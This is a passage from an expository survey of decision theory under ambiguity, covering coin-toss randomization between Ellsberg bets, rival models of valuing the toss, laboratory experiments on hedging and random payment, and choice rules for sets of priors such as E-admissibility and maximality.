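Saito compared two gambles to show why someone might not treat the trees alike. In one, a fair coin determines whether the person bets on red or on black. In the other, the coin determines whether the person gets a sure win or a sure loss. Both give an even chance of winning whichever ball is drawn, so a person who evaluates each state separately finds no difference. A person who evaluates each outcome of the coin toss finds two ambiguous bets in the first gamble and no ambiguity in the second.

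Saito's formula is a weighted average of the two assessments. For a coin that selects f with probability λ and g with probability 1 − λ, the value is

δV(λf + (1 − λ)g) + (1 − δ)[λV(f) + (1 − λ)V(g)].

With δ = 1 the agent follows Raiffa's calculation completely, and with δ = 0 the agent gains nothing from the toss. For the urn, a fair coin is worth 0.5δ + 0.3(1 − δ) = 0.3 + 0.2δ. Earlier models of games between ambiguity-averse players used one extreme or the other, and Saito notes that each can give implausible predictions.

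People can randomize in their heads, so an observer may never see the coin. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, therefore studied choices between menus of acts. A menu is worth as much as the best randomization over its acts, calculated by the same formula. A menu with only the bet on red is worth 0.3, and one with bets on both colours is worth 0.3 + 0.2δ, so the amount a person would pay to choose the colour reveals δ. This makes precise Ellsberg's complaint that Raiffa's students could choose their colour while his own subjects could not.

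Saito describes δ as the agent's subjective belief that randomizing eliminates the effects of uncertainty, and considers any value between 0 and 1 legitimate. This is an odd sort of belief, because if the coin is independent and the agent follows it, the even chance in every state can be shown by arithmetic alone. δ is easier to understand as a measure of how far the agent judges the plan as a whole rather than the bets it might lead to.

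### Ke and Zhang's scenarios

Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, explain a partial benefit differently. Their agent believes that part of the uncertainty was settled before the toss and that the rest will be settled after it. Nature has already picked a *scenario*, which is a set of priors, and will pick a prior from that set once the agent has moved. The agent knows the possible scenarios but not which one holds. If 𝓜 is the collection of scenarios, an early toss between f and g is worth

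min over M in 𝓜 of [λ × (worst case of f in M) + (1 − λ) × (worst case of g in M)].

Tossing a coin can hedge against not knowing the scenario, because the outer minimum comes before the average over the coin, but it cannot hedge against the inner minima, which come after the coin.

Suppose somebody has already chosen one of two suppliers to fill the urn. The first would set the chance of red between 0.3 and 0.5, and the second between 0.5 and 0.7. The chosen supplier will decide the exact mix after the toss.

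| Option | Worst case, red 0.3 to 0.5 | Worst case, red 0.5 to 0.7 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Bet on black | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fair coin before the draw | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fair coin after the draw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A bet on either colour alone is worth 0.3, because the supplier may be the one less favourable to that colour. A coin tossed before the draw is worth 0.4, the average of 0.3 and 0.5, with either supplier. Only a toss after the draw reaches 0.5, since it also protects against the supplier's later decision. If the agent thought that a single scenario covered the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7, the early coin would be worth 0.3, the same as a bet on either colour. If each scenario contained just one prior, so that nothing remained to be settled after the toss, the early coin would be worth 0.5.

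These two scenarios are equivalent to Saito's formula with δ = ½ and priors from 0.3 to 0.7. Averaging any chance of red μ in that range with the whole range, with equal weight on each, gives an interval from 0.5μ + 0.15 to 0.5μ + 0.35. This is the first supplier's range at μ = 0.3 and the second's at μ = 0.7, and no interval in between gives a lower value than both of these. The same construction works for any δ between 0 and 1, which is why Akita and Nakamura can describe Saito's rule as a special case of Ke and Zhang's.

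In the scenarios, the benefit of an early toss depends on how much remains undecided when the coin lands. That helps in the suppliers' case, but in Ellsberg's experiment nobody changes the urn after the toss, so the agent has no obvious reason to value the coin at less than 0.5.

### An agent who dislikes the early toss

Saito's 2011 formula also allows δ to be negative, which can make an early toss worth less than either of two equally good bets. Akita and Nakamura give a reason why an agent might dislike the toss, using the bets on the temperature in Athens and in Beijing. A bet on Athens requires a view about Athens only, but if a coin will choose the city, both temperatures matter. The coin adds this complication without providing a hedge, since the agent will still end up with one ambiguous bet or the other.

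They model this by letting the agent choose how ambiguous the world looks, at a price. Excluding priors takes mental effort, so a smaller set M has a higher cost c(M). The agent picks one set for the whole gamble, and an early toss is worth

max over M of [λ × (worst case of f in M) + (1 − λ) × (worst case of g in M) − c(M)].

Suppose again that the chance lies between 0.3 and 0.7 in each city, and that thinking a city through lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 and settles that city's chance at 0.5. Bets on Athens and Beijing are then each worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If a fair coin will choose the city, the bet is worth only 0.3, whether the agent thinks through neither city, one (½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.3 − 0.1) or both (0.5 − 0.2).

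Another of their examples involves no mental costs. The agent may use any interval of probabilities of length 0.5, such as 0 to 0.5 or 0.5 to 1. The agent uses 0.5 to 1 for a bet on an event and 0 to 0.5 for a bet against it, so both bets are worth 0.5. If a coin tossed before the draw chooses between the bets, the agent must use one interval for both, and the value drops to 0.25. The agent values single bets and tosses after the draw just as an expected-utility maximizer with a prior of one half would, so only a toss before the draw can distinguish the agent from the maximizer.

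The dislike depends on having to form a view before the coin lands. In the temperature example, an agent who could wait would see the result, think about whichever city came up, and still get 0.4. Akita and Nakamura's model is most convincing when someone has to prepare for both bets in advance.

### Tossing again

A chooser who does value the early toss has a reason not to carry out its result. Suppose this person values a toss at 0.5, tosses, and gets heads, which means betting on red. That bet is worth 0.3 and another toss is worth 0.5, so the chooser tosses again, and the next result is no more acceptable than the last.

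Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, describe the same problem for lotteries with known probabilities. Some people who violate expected utility also prefer tossing a coin between two equally good lotteries to taking either one. They add that the problem looks worse when the lotteries are not quite equally good. If r lies between 0.35 and 0.7, for example, red is worth 0.35 and black 0.3. A fair coin is still worth 0.5, but whenever it selects black, the chooser would rather bet on red.

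If tosses are free and there is no deadline, the chooser never places a bet. With a deadline, the last toss determines the bet, and the earlier ones do no harm. If each toss costs 0.01, a chooser who ignores what earlier tosses cost gains 0.5 − 0.01 − 0.3 = 0.19 by tossing again. After 50 tosses the chooser has spent 0.5, the full value of an even chance of the prize, and still faces the same decision.

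Any strict preference for an early toss between equally good bets leads to this, including Saito's rule with δ above 0 and the 0.4 in Ke and Zhang's example. A similar reversal occurs with a sure payoff of 0.35, because Ke and Zhang's agent prefers the coin to the sure payoff but then prefers the sure payoff to whichever bet the coin selects. Akita and Nakamura count it as an advantage of their model that an agent who dislikes early tosses never reverses in this way.

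Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2014), in *Randomization and Dynamic Consistency*, prove that dynamic consistency rules out a strict preference for tossing the coin before the draw. *Dynamic consistency* means that, after learning something new, the agent still prefers to carry out the plan that was best beforehand. Suppose an agent finds bets on red and black equally good, and seeing the coin's result, which gives no information about the urn, doesn't change that. The agent can choose between the plans "red on heads, black on tails" and "red either way". Both plans bet on red after heads, and after tails they lead to bets the agent likes equally. A dynamically consistent agent must therefore be indifferent between the plans at the start, so the early toss is no better than a bet on red. The agent can still strictly prefer some tosses after the draw, if there is no moment at which the agent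 knows the coin's result but not the ball's colour.

One can deny the argument's premise that a bet on red is worth the same after heads as it was before the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, separate two principles that produce the conflict. *Reduction* requires valuing a plan by what it gives in each complete course of events, which makes the coin worth 0.5. *Consequentialism*, in their sense, requires a choice to depend only on what can still happen, which makes the bet on red worth 0.3 after heads. Someone who values the early toss at 0.3 from the start gives up reduction, while someone who wants to keep the benefit of the coin has to give up consequentialism or avoid the later choice.

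### Binding oneself and keeping to the plan

If red and black are the only options and there is just one toss, none of this matters, because the chooser is indifferent between the colours and may as well follow the coin. Commitment becomes necessary when an option better than 0.3 is still available after the toss, such as the known urn with 49 winning balls.

Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish three ways of handling such a situation. A *myopic* chooser does whatever looks best at the moment, and so tosses the coin, dislikes the bet it selects and bets on the known urn instead. A *sophisticated* chooser foresees this and bets on the known urn without tossing the coin. A *resolute* chooser tosses the coin and bets on the colour it selects. Over many urns, whatever they contain, the resolute chooser wins about 50% of the time and the other two win about 49%.

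A sophisticated chooser can get the extra 1% by having someone else toss the coin and place the bet, and should be willing to pay up to 0.01 for this. Kuzmics and colleagues offered their subjects a third-party toss of this kind. Hiding the result from the chooser would work nearly as well, because a chooser who doesn't know how the coin landed still regards the bet as an even chance and has no reason to change it. The same chooser would turn down a free offer to learn the result, knowing that it would lead to a bet on the known urn. Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that a preference for randomizing sometimes brings an aversion to information, which critics treat as a sign of irrationality.

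Binding oneself to the coin's result solves the practical problem if a trustworthy third party is available. But it only stops the later judgement from having any effect. The chooser still regards the coin as the best plan before the toss and as a mistake after it.

A resolute chooser doesn't need the third party. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this way of choosing in 1990. The extra 1% is a good argument for being able to choose this way, but a weaker argument for following the coin on a particular occasion. Once the coin has landed heads, red is worth 0.3 by the chooser's own rule and the known urn is worth 0.49. The even chance that justified the plan depended partly on tails, which didn't occur. Unless the chooser's preferences have changed, following the coin now means acting against them.

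### Machina's reply

The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that the agent's preferences should change after the toss. He treated a risk already borne like a meal already eaten, which is over but can still affect what the person wants next. As Dekel and colleagues summarize the proposal, preferences after the toss derive from those before it by conditioning on the risk borne. The agent still values the whole plan, including the branch that did not occur.

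Suppose the agent planned to choose red on heads and black on tails, and the coin has landed heads. The agent now values an option x as V(½x + ½ black), where black is the choice planned for tails. If x is another fair toss, the overall plan gives red with probability ¼ and black with probability ¾. Its worst-case value, at r = 0.7, is ¼ × 0.7 + ¾ × 0.3 = 0.4.

| Option after heads | Value looking only ahead | Value counting the tails branch |
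|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Toss again | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Known urn, 49 winning balls | 0.49 | 0.395 |
| Bet on black | 0.3 | 0.3 |

By Machina's reasoning, betting on red is now the best option, so the person tosses the coin once instead of endlessly. In general, if the original plan was the best one available, departing from it on one branch produces a plan that was available from the start and was no better. Ellsberg's answer to Pratt, that he would not pay to switch urns after the toss, fits this reasoning.

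The drawback is that branches that did not occur affect the choice. Suppose that tails would have led to a bet on the known urn instead of a bet on black. After heads, keeping the bet on red is then worth ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.49 = 0.395, and switching to the known urn is worth 0.49, so the agent switches. In both cases the coin has landed heads, and the urns and available bets are the same. Dekel and colleagues show that the approach also conflicts with backward induction, the usual method of solving a game from its last moves, which treats what remains of the game as a separate problem.

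In some cases the past plainly should count. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss an example from the economist Peter Diamond in which someone has to give an indivisible good to Robbie or Bobbie, who are equally deserving. Tossing a coin seems fairer than just giving it to one of them. If Robbie wins the toss, the giver has no reason to toss again, because Bobbie has had his chance. Giving Robbie the good after a fair toss differs from giving it to him outright, even after the coin has landed. Machina used a similar case, of a mother with one treat and two children.

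Bradley and Stefánsson explain this by proposing that chances matter in themselves and have diminishing marginal value, so that a 50% chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good. They extend the explanation to Ellsberg's bets, where a person may value knowing what the chances are. The extension is less convincing once the coin has landed. Bobbie's complaint can be answered by pointing out that he had an equal chance. The bettor, however, wanted a definite chance of winning $100, and after heads that chance is the unknown proportion of red balls. Having had a definite chance earlier benefits only someone who cares how they came to hold a bet, as Ellsberg did. That person must also remember the toss, because if they knew only that they held a bet on red, they would again face a worst case of 0.3.

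## What people do when they are offered a coin

Schmeidler's axiom links two attitudes that a person could hold separately: a dislike of bets with unknown odds and a liking for a coin toss between two such bets. By 2008 experimenters had observed the first attitude many times, but Dominiak and Schnedler knew of no test of whether the same people also had the second. They ran their own in a laboratory in Mannheim and reported it in *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization* (2009).

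### Pricing a coin toss

The 90 subjects, mostly students, saw two urns of 20 table-tennis balls. One held equal numbers of white and yellow balls, and the other held an unknown mixture. Subjects valued several kinds of ticket, each paying 10 cents if it won. For each kind, they made twenty choices between the ticket and a sure sum, and the point where they switched gave the ticket's value to within half a cent. Four kinds were bets on one colour from one urn. Another, the "chameleon ticket", became a yellow ticket for the unknown urn if a coin landed heads and a white one if tails.

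About 55% of the subjects preferred the known urn. The axiom applies most directly to the 35 of them who valued white and yellow tickets for the unknown urn equally. Only 6 of these 35 valued the chameleon ticket more than a ticket of fixed colour, while 17 valued it the same and 12 valued it less.

Backward reasoning can easily explain the 17 people who were indifferent to the toss, because a maxmin chooser who works back through the decision tree gains nothing from a toss before the draw. Eichberger and Kelsey's model, which treats the coin as part of the state, also predicts indifference. Another 12 people disliked the toss, which no leading theory of the time predicted. Akita and Nakamura have since built a model that does.

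Dominiak and Schnedler suggest that these subjects may have disliked giving up control, or valued anything complicated less. They found some evidence for the second explanation. Another ticket gave the subject either a bet on heads or the amount of cash they had said was equally good, depending on a ball drawn from the unknown urn. The draw should make no difference, but 37% of all subjects valued this ticket below a plain bet on heads.

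The payment scheme weakens the result. Subjects received every ticket they had chosen, up to 160 in all, with a separate draw for each kind. Someone who valued yellow and white tickets equally held the same number of each, and could expect half of them to win whatever the urn contained. Such a person already had a hedge by the time the chameleon ticket came up, and so had less reason to pay for another. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in a working-paper version of *Randomize at your own Risk*, object that paying for every choice fully insures anyone who considers the decisions together, and that the stakes were trivial. Dominiak and Schnedler had tried to prevent such planning by not telling subjects which tickets were coming.

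### A hedge at no cost

Oechssler, Rau and Roomets (2016), in *Hedging and Ambiguity*, avoided this problem by asking each of 178 people in Heidelberg for a single plan. A bag held 24 marbles, blue and yellow in unknown proportions. Subjects wrote down which colour they would bet on if a coin landed heads and which if it landed tails, and a correct bet won €5. Anyone who named two different colours had an even chance of winning, whatever the colour of the marble drawn. The experimenters carried out the plan, so nobody could back out after the toss.

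In the first group, the draw came before the toss. About a third of these subjects named two colours, fewer than the half expected from random answers. In the second group, the toss came before the draw, and in the third, somebody tossed the coin under a cup before the subjects wrote down their plans. The proportion was similar in all three groups.

These results show that few people look for a hedge even when it costs nothing. They don't show that ambiguity-averse people reject one, because the experiment had no urn with a known mix of colors, so there was no way to tell which subjects were ambiguity averse. Subjects who thought blue even slightly more likely than yellow should have named blue twice. Many more people named blue twice than yellow twice, perhaps because blue came first on the answer sheet.

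The published version, *Hedging, ambiguity, and the reversal of order axiom* (Oechssler, Rau and Roomets, 2019), again reports little hedging and no effect of the order. According to Baillon and colleagues, about half of its subjects hedged, whatever their attitude to ambiguity. People who don't care whether they hedge would do so about as often by chance.

### When the payment scheme is itself a coin

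A single choice often does not reveal a person's attitude to ambiguity. Someone who prefers the known urn for a bet on red may think that the unknown urn contains few red balls. Experimenters therefore ask about both colours, but if they paid for both answers, a subject could bet on each colour from the unknown urn and collect one prize for certain. To prevent this, they usually pay for only one answer, picked at random, which economists call the *random incentive system*.

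Paying for one randomly picked question works for an expected-utility maximizer because the best answer to each question is the same whether or not the other question exists. For an ambiguity-averse person, the device that picks the question can serve as Raiffa's coin, because choosing the unknown urn for both questions gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. If the unknown urn also pays slightly more, this person should choose it both times, which makes them look like someone who doesn't mind ambiguity. The subject can't back out after the question is picked, because the experimenter has already collected the answers.

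Whether random payment hides ambiguity aversion in this way depends on how subjects think about the experiment. Subjects who *isolate* treat each question as if it were the only one and answer truthfully, while those who *integrate* treat all the questions as one problem and can see the hedge.

*Randomize at Your Own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) measured how many people do each. Its 434 subjects could bet on a bag with one red and one blue chip to win €10, or on a bag with two chips of unknown colours to win €10.20. Because of the extra 20 cents, only people who definitely disliked ambiguity would choose the known bag.

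One group picked a colour and then made a single choice between the bags, with no random payment. A second group answered for both colours after drawing a sealed envelope containing the question that would count. A third group also answered for both, and a die picked the question after the chips had been drawn from the bags. Aoyama and Hanaki (2025) repeated these three treatments in a revised version of *Experimental Evaluation of Random Incentive System under Ambiguity*. Their sessions ran from November 2024 to April 2025 with 333 students at four Japanese universities. The table gives the share of subjects who always chose the known bag.

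| Payment | Baillon and colleagues | Aoyama and Hanaki |
|---|---|---|
| One choice, no random payment | 50% (42 of 84) | 35.5% (39 of 110) |
| Question picked before the answers | 28.7% (25 of 87) | 45.5% (51 of 112) |
| Question picked after the chips | 25.3% (22 of 87) | 40.5% (45 of 111) |

In the original experiment, random payment cut the share of visibly ambiguity-averse subjects almost in half. Baillon and colleagues concluded that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects had integrated their decisions. Random answers would also produce a fall from 50% to 25%, but all four combinations of answers would then be equally common. Of the 174 subjects in the two random-payment groups, 72 chose the unknown bag twice and 15 chose it for red alone. Results were similar in two further groups that answered six questions instead of two.

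The sealed envelope was supposed to prevent hedging. In a companion paper, *Experimental Elicitation of Ambiguity Attitude Using the Random Incentive System*, Baillon, Halevy and Li had proposed picking the question before subjects answer. A subject who works back through the tree would then value each bet separately and answer truthfully. The researchers wrote that they were "genuinely surprised" when the envelope made no difference. The subjects who hedged seem to have treated a toss before the draw like a toss after it, as Raiffa did.

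In Ke and Zhang's model, a coin gives no protection against anything decided after the toss, which suggests another way to remove the hedge. Baillon and colleagues tried this in 2020 with 215 new subjects, filling the unknown bag only after the subjects had drawn their envelopes. The share who revealed ambiguity aversion was still 11 percentage points lower than without random payment. That would mean about a quarter of the ambiguity-averse subjects hedged regardless of the timing, but the evidence is weak because the pandemic ended the study early and a gap of that size would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

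In the same study, Baillon and colleagues tested whether subjects chose a colour by tossing a coin in their heads. If they did, Ke and Zhang's model predicts that filling the bag after the choice would make the toss useless, so more subjects would avoid the unknown bag. The researchers found no sign of such an increase.

### A failed replication

By contrast, Aoyama and Hanaki found that the share of visibly ambiguity-averse subjects in Japan was slightly higher with random payment than without it, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The samples were large enough to give a 90% probability of detecting an effect as big as the original one.

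A second experiment, with another 340 students, gave subjects more reason to hedge. The known box had 9 winning balls out of 20, so choosing it twice gave a 45% chance of the prize, while choosing the unknown box twice gave a 50% chance. With random payment, 49.1% of subjects still chose the known box both times. In a comparison group that made only one choice, 44.2% chose the known box. Subjects who chose the known box twice could have raised their chance of winning by five percentage points, without giving anything up, if they had treated the two questions as one problem.

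Aoyama and Hanaki conjecture that their subjects were more inclined to isolate, meaning to consider each decision separately. The share of people who did so ranged from 28% to about 70% in earlier studies of how people combine decisions, so samples can differ this much. But nobody has yet measured both tendencies in the same people, so the finding that half of ambiguity-averse people integrate has been shown in only one set of subjects. We also can't learn from the Japanese results whether the order of coin and draw matters, because people who isolate have no hedge for the order to affect.

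Experimenters could avoid the problem by asking each person only one question, but they would learn less. A subject who picks a colour and then chooses the unknown bag may like ambiguity, be indifferent to it or think the chosen colour is more likely. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to either ask more questions and assume that subjects treat each one in isolation, or ask one question and assume that they consider both colours equally likely. Baillon and colleagues' own data cast doubt on the second assumption too, since 32 of the 42 people who chose the unknown bag in the single-choice group had bet on blue.

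Estimates of how common ambiguity aversion is also depend on whose choices are studied. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested whether each subject's choices satisfied the full set of expected-utility axioms, using subjects at two Californian universities. Choices fitted expected utility as well when the odds were unknown as when they were known, but unknown odds left more room for rival theories, and subjects differed widely. A person whose choices fit expected utility has no reason to flip a coin, so an average taste for randomizing may describe few people in the sample.

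### Offering the mixture directly

*Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets* (Schmidt 2019) used people's taste for mixing to measure their beliefs. In a pilot in Frankfurt, 43 subjects could win €10 by betting on a draw from an urn of 90 balls. They knew that 30 were blue, but not how many had dots. At each of several odds, they chose between a bet on an event, a bet against it, and a mixture of the two with a fixed chance of winning.

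At one set of odds, for example, a bet on a dotted ball gives a 70% chance of the prize if the ball has dots, a bet against it gives a 30% chance if it doesn't, and the mixture gives a 21% chance either way. A person who puts the probability of dots at 0.3 finds all three equally good. At any other single probability, one of the two bets is better than the mixture. A maxmin chooser who puts the probability between 0.2 and 0.5 values the bet on dots at 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, the bet against at 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the mixture at 0.21. Someone who prefers the mixture at two or more different odds therefore can't be relying on a single probability.

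About 45% of the subjects chose to randomize for the dotted ball, compared with 15% for a blue ball, which they knew had a one-third chance of being drawn. The 15% roughly measures how often people randomize through confusion or carelessness. Schmidt also paid subjects for a randomly selected question, so those who treated the questions as a single decision could have hedged across them instead.

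The mixture was much more popular here than in Mannheim, perhaps partly because it looked different. Schmidt's subjects saw a fixed chance of winning, whereas the chameleon ticket was a coin toss between two bets on an unknown urn, so its buyers had to work out that it won half the time.

### Explaining the coin

Kuzmics and colleagues tested whether an explanation changes what people choose. They gave each of 364 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, a single choice with a $10 prize, without random payment. All could bet on white from the urn with 49 winning balls, or on green or yellow from the unknown urn. About half could also choose a coin toss between green and yellow, and another student tossed the coin after drawing the balls.

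After a full description of the bets, some subjects watched short videos. One video went through each possible ball and explained that betting by coin toss wins half the time in either case. A second went through each result of the coin toss and explained that the chance of winning is then unknown. Both ended with a reminder that white wins 49% of the time, and neither recommended a choice. Subjects who weren't offered a coin heard about an imaginary one they could toss in their heads.

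| Videos watched | No coin option: bet on white | Coin option: bet on white | Coin option: chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% (26 of 58) | 37% (20 of 54) | 26% (14 of 54) |
| Ball by ball | 27% (12 of 44) | 29% (14 of 48) | 67% (32 of 48) |
| Heads and tails | not tested | 41% (18 of 44) | 41% (18 of 44) |
| Both | 58% (35 of 60) | 23% (13 of 56) | 55% (31 of 56) |

The videos added no facts about the bets, so they should not have changed the choices of subjects who fully understood the description. Kuzmics and colleagues infer that many people's first choices reflected confusion as well as preference. They mention a related experiment by Jabarian and Lazarus in which subjects won if two draws from the same urn matched in colour. If r is the share of one colour, the chance of a match is r² + (1 − r)², which is never less than one half. The unknown urn is therefore at least as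 good as an even one, yet many subjects still avoided it. Avoiding it in that experiment is a mistake, and some people who avoid it in Ellsberg's experiment may be making a mistake too.

After both videos, betting on white became more common when no coin was offered and less common when one was. Classical theories of ambiguity aversion allow the bet without a coin but rule it out with one, while expected utility rules it out in both cases. Taken separately, the rise could well be chance, and the evidence for the fall is borderline. The gap between 58% and 23% is much too large to be chance, but the researchers chose that comparison only after seeing the data.

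The ball-by-ball video raised the share who chose the coin from 26% to 67%. Few of the people it drew to the coin would otherwise have bet on white, since the share betting on white fell by only 8 percentage points, while the share picking green or yellow outright fell from 37% to 4%. Someone with a single prior of one half is indifferent between the coin and either colour, so a slight influence from the video would be enough to make that person choose the coin. We therefore can't tell from these shares how many subjects had come to value the coin for itself.

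There is also little sign that people used the imaginary coin. A fair coin would have split their bets roughly evenly, but among subjects who had no coin option and watched only the ball-by-ball video, 24 bet on green and 8 on yellow, the same numbers as among those who watched no video.

Kuzmics and colleagues call a choice normatively appealing to a person who still makes it after thorough reflection, a usage they trace to Ellsberg's thesis. By that standard, Raiffa was too confident that explanation would stop people preferring the known urn. When subjects had no coin option, hearing both sides did not make white any less popular. But an experiment of this kind can't decide whether Raiffa was right about rationality, because it only measures how many students each video persuades. Both videos are accurate, and they correspond to two decision trees that differ only in whether the coin is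 tossed before or after the ball is drawn. If popularity settled the question, it would also count in favour of betting on white when a better option was on the list, as 13 people did after watching both videos.

Those 13 are 23% of their group, and no theory the researchers considered can explain them, including those in which the order of coin toss and draw matters. Subtracting that 23% from the 58% who bet on white without a coin option leaves up to 35% who may be ambiguity averse in the classical sense. Nobody faced both sets of options, so this assumes that the two groups were alike. These people would bet on white if left to themselves but take the coin if somebody else tossed it and placed the bet. Kuzmics and colleagues expect such people to want a way to commit to a random choice outside the laboratory too, and suggest looking for products that already provide one.

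## Three bets and an interval of probabilities: how rival decision rules treat mixing

Someone who holds a set of priors can rank options by their worst case, but philosophers and statisticians have proposed other rules, and the rules differ in how they treat randomizing between options with a coin. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare three rules on a small example in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. An event H has a probability p between 0.25 and 0.75. Bet f pays 1 if H occurs and nothing otherwise, bet g pays 1 if H does not occur and nothing otherwise, and bet h pays 0.4 for certain, all in units of utility.

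As with the bets on red and black from Ellsberg's unknown urn, f and g each have a worst case of 0.25, and their even mixture is worth 0.5 under every prior. Under maxmin expected utility, a decision-maker therefore chooses h if there is no coin to flip. If there is one, she chooses the even mixture of f and g, because no other mixture guarantees as much.

*E-admissibility*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi introduced in 1974, permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one prior in the set. Bet f is best when p is at least one half, and g is best when p is at most one half. Whatever p is, one of them is worth at least 0.5, so h is never best and E-admissibility rejects it. Adding a coin flip doesn't change that, but it makes mixtures of f and g permitted, because they all tie for best when p is exactly one half.

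*Maximality*, which the statistician Peter Walley defended in 1991, rejects an option only if some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every prior. Bet f is better than h only when p is above 0.4, and g is better than h only when p is below 0.6, so all three options survive. Once mixtures are available, maximality rejects h, because the fair coin has a higher expected utility under every prior, as does any coin that selects f with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7.

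| Rule | Permitted without mixing | Permitted with mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | h | the even mixture of f and g |
| E-admissibility | f, g | f, g and every mixture of the two |
| Maximality | f, g, h | f, g and every mixture of the two |

E-admissibility and maximality differ only in the order of two phrases. For an option a on a menu M and a set of priors C:

- a is E-admissible if there is a p in C such that, for every b in M, E_p[a] ≥ E_p[b].
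- a is maximal if, for every b in M, there is a p in C such that E_p[a] ≥ E_p[b].

Seamus Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, pictures the priors as members of a committee. An option is E-admissible if at least one member likes it best. It is maximal if it has at least one supporter against each rival, and the supporters can be different members. A member who puts p at 0.3 prefers h to f, and a member who puts it at 0.7 prefers h to g, but no member likes h best.

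Levi, defending E-admissibility against both alternatives in 1999, complained that "Maximiners mandate what maximalists allow". Without a coin, that is what happens to h.

### Required or merely permitted

Maxmin expected utility requires tossing the coin, while E-admissibility only permits it. A maxmin chooser would pay up to 0.1 for the coin, because it raises the best guaranteed expected value from 0.4 to 0.5. E-admissibility rules out paying anything. At a price of 0.01, for example, the coin is worth 0.49 under every prior, while at least one of f and g is worth 0.5 or more under each prior. Maximality permits paying up to 0.1 for the coin but doesn't require it.

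E-admissibility can even rule out a free coin flip. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, show that a mixture is E-admissible exactly when all the options it uses tie for best under some prior that the agent takes seriously. The options f and g tie only when p is 0.5. Suppose the agent takes seriously only the estimates of two experts, one who puts p at 0.25 and one who puts it at 0.75. The first expert values g at 0.75, the second values f at 0.75, and both value the coin at only 0.5. E-admissibility rules out the coin because neither expert thinks it is best. Maxmin expected utility still requires it, because the worst cases are the same as for the whole interval. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, discuss a case of this kind.

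So it matters under E-admissibility whether the set of priors is convex. It doesn't matter under maxmin, because adding averages of priors never changes the minimum expected utility. Under E-admissibility, an agent who wants to toss a coin between f and g must regard one half as a reasonable probability, not merely as a compromise between two experts who both reject it.

### When mixing brings the rules together

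Once mixtures are on the menu, E-admissibility and maximality permit the same options in the example. Walley proved that they always do so if the menu contains every mixture of its options and the set of priors is closed and convex. The minimax theorem explains why, at least for menus built from finitely many acts. Let a be an option that is not best under any prior in C. Under each prior, some act then beats a by a positive margin. Because C is closed, there is a smallest such margin, d, which is also positive. By the minimax theorem,

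max over mixtures m of (min over p in C of E_p[m − a]) = min over p in C of (max over acts b of E_p[b − a]) = d.

A single mixture therefore beats option a by at least d under every prior, so maximality rejects a too. For h, d is 0.1, which occurs when p is one half, and the mixture is the fair coin.

When the chooser can randomize, the maxmin choice is also E-admissible, because it maximizes expected utility under the least favourable prior. Maxmin choosers therefore never pick an option that Levi's rule forbids, and the two rules differ only in whether they require hedging.

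Schervish and colleagues extend Walley's result to open sets of priors, provided that the menu consists of mixtures of finitely many acts. They also show that it can fail if the set contains only part of its own boundary. Their example has three states, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and three options:

- a sure payoff of 0.2
- a bet that pays 1 in state 1 and nothing otherwise
- an act k that pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states

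The set contains every prior with p₁ ≤ 1/3 and p₂ ≤ 2p₁, except those on the edge p₂ = 2p₁ with p₁ ≤ 0.2. The expected utility of k is 0.2 − 2p₁ + p₂, which reaches 0.2 only where p₂ = 2p₁. The bet on state 1 is better when p₁ is above 0.2, so k could tie for best only on the excluded part of the edge. E-admissibility therefore rejects k, because no prior in the set makes it best.

Yet nothing beats k under every prior. The sure payoff only ties with it on the part of the edge that remains, and any mixture that includes the bet on state 1 is worth less than k near the missing part. Maximality therefore keeps k, even with all mixtures available. Adding the missing edge would make k E-admissible and restore the agreement. People can rarely say whether their range of probabilities includes its endpoints, so this exception matters mainly for the theory. The case of the two experts is a more practical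 exception. Their set of priors isn't convex, and the coin is maximal but not E-admissible.

### Does a mixture count if nobody can use it?

Without a coin, the two rules disagree about h. Troffaes suggests that an option may not deserve to be called optimal if a mixture of its rivals would beat it under every prior. Seamus Bradley finds this an odd requirement, since the chooser has to pick from a menu that doesn't include the mixture.

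The disagreement is over one axiom, *mixing*, which requires that any option that is unacceptable when mixtures are on the menu is also unacceptable without them. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) proves that, given basic coherence and a continuity condition, a choice rule satisfies this axiom exactly when it is E-admissibility for some set of priors. *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (2021) argues for the axiom. If an agent thinks that some other quantity has indeterminate odds and is entirely unrelated to Y, then, on a demanding account of unrelatedness, the agent's choices among gambles on Y must follow E-admissibility.

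Not every decision can be made by tossing a coin. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) points out that health-economic models compare discrete strategies, which often can't be randomized. In such a case h is the only option that guarantees 0.4, and it doesn't help that a coin would have guaranteed more. A defender of E-admissibility has a better reason to reject h, which is that either f or g must be better than h whatever the probability is. But the chooser doesn't know which, and choosing the wrong one could mean an expected utility of 0.25.

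### Seidenfeld's case for E-admissibility

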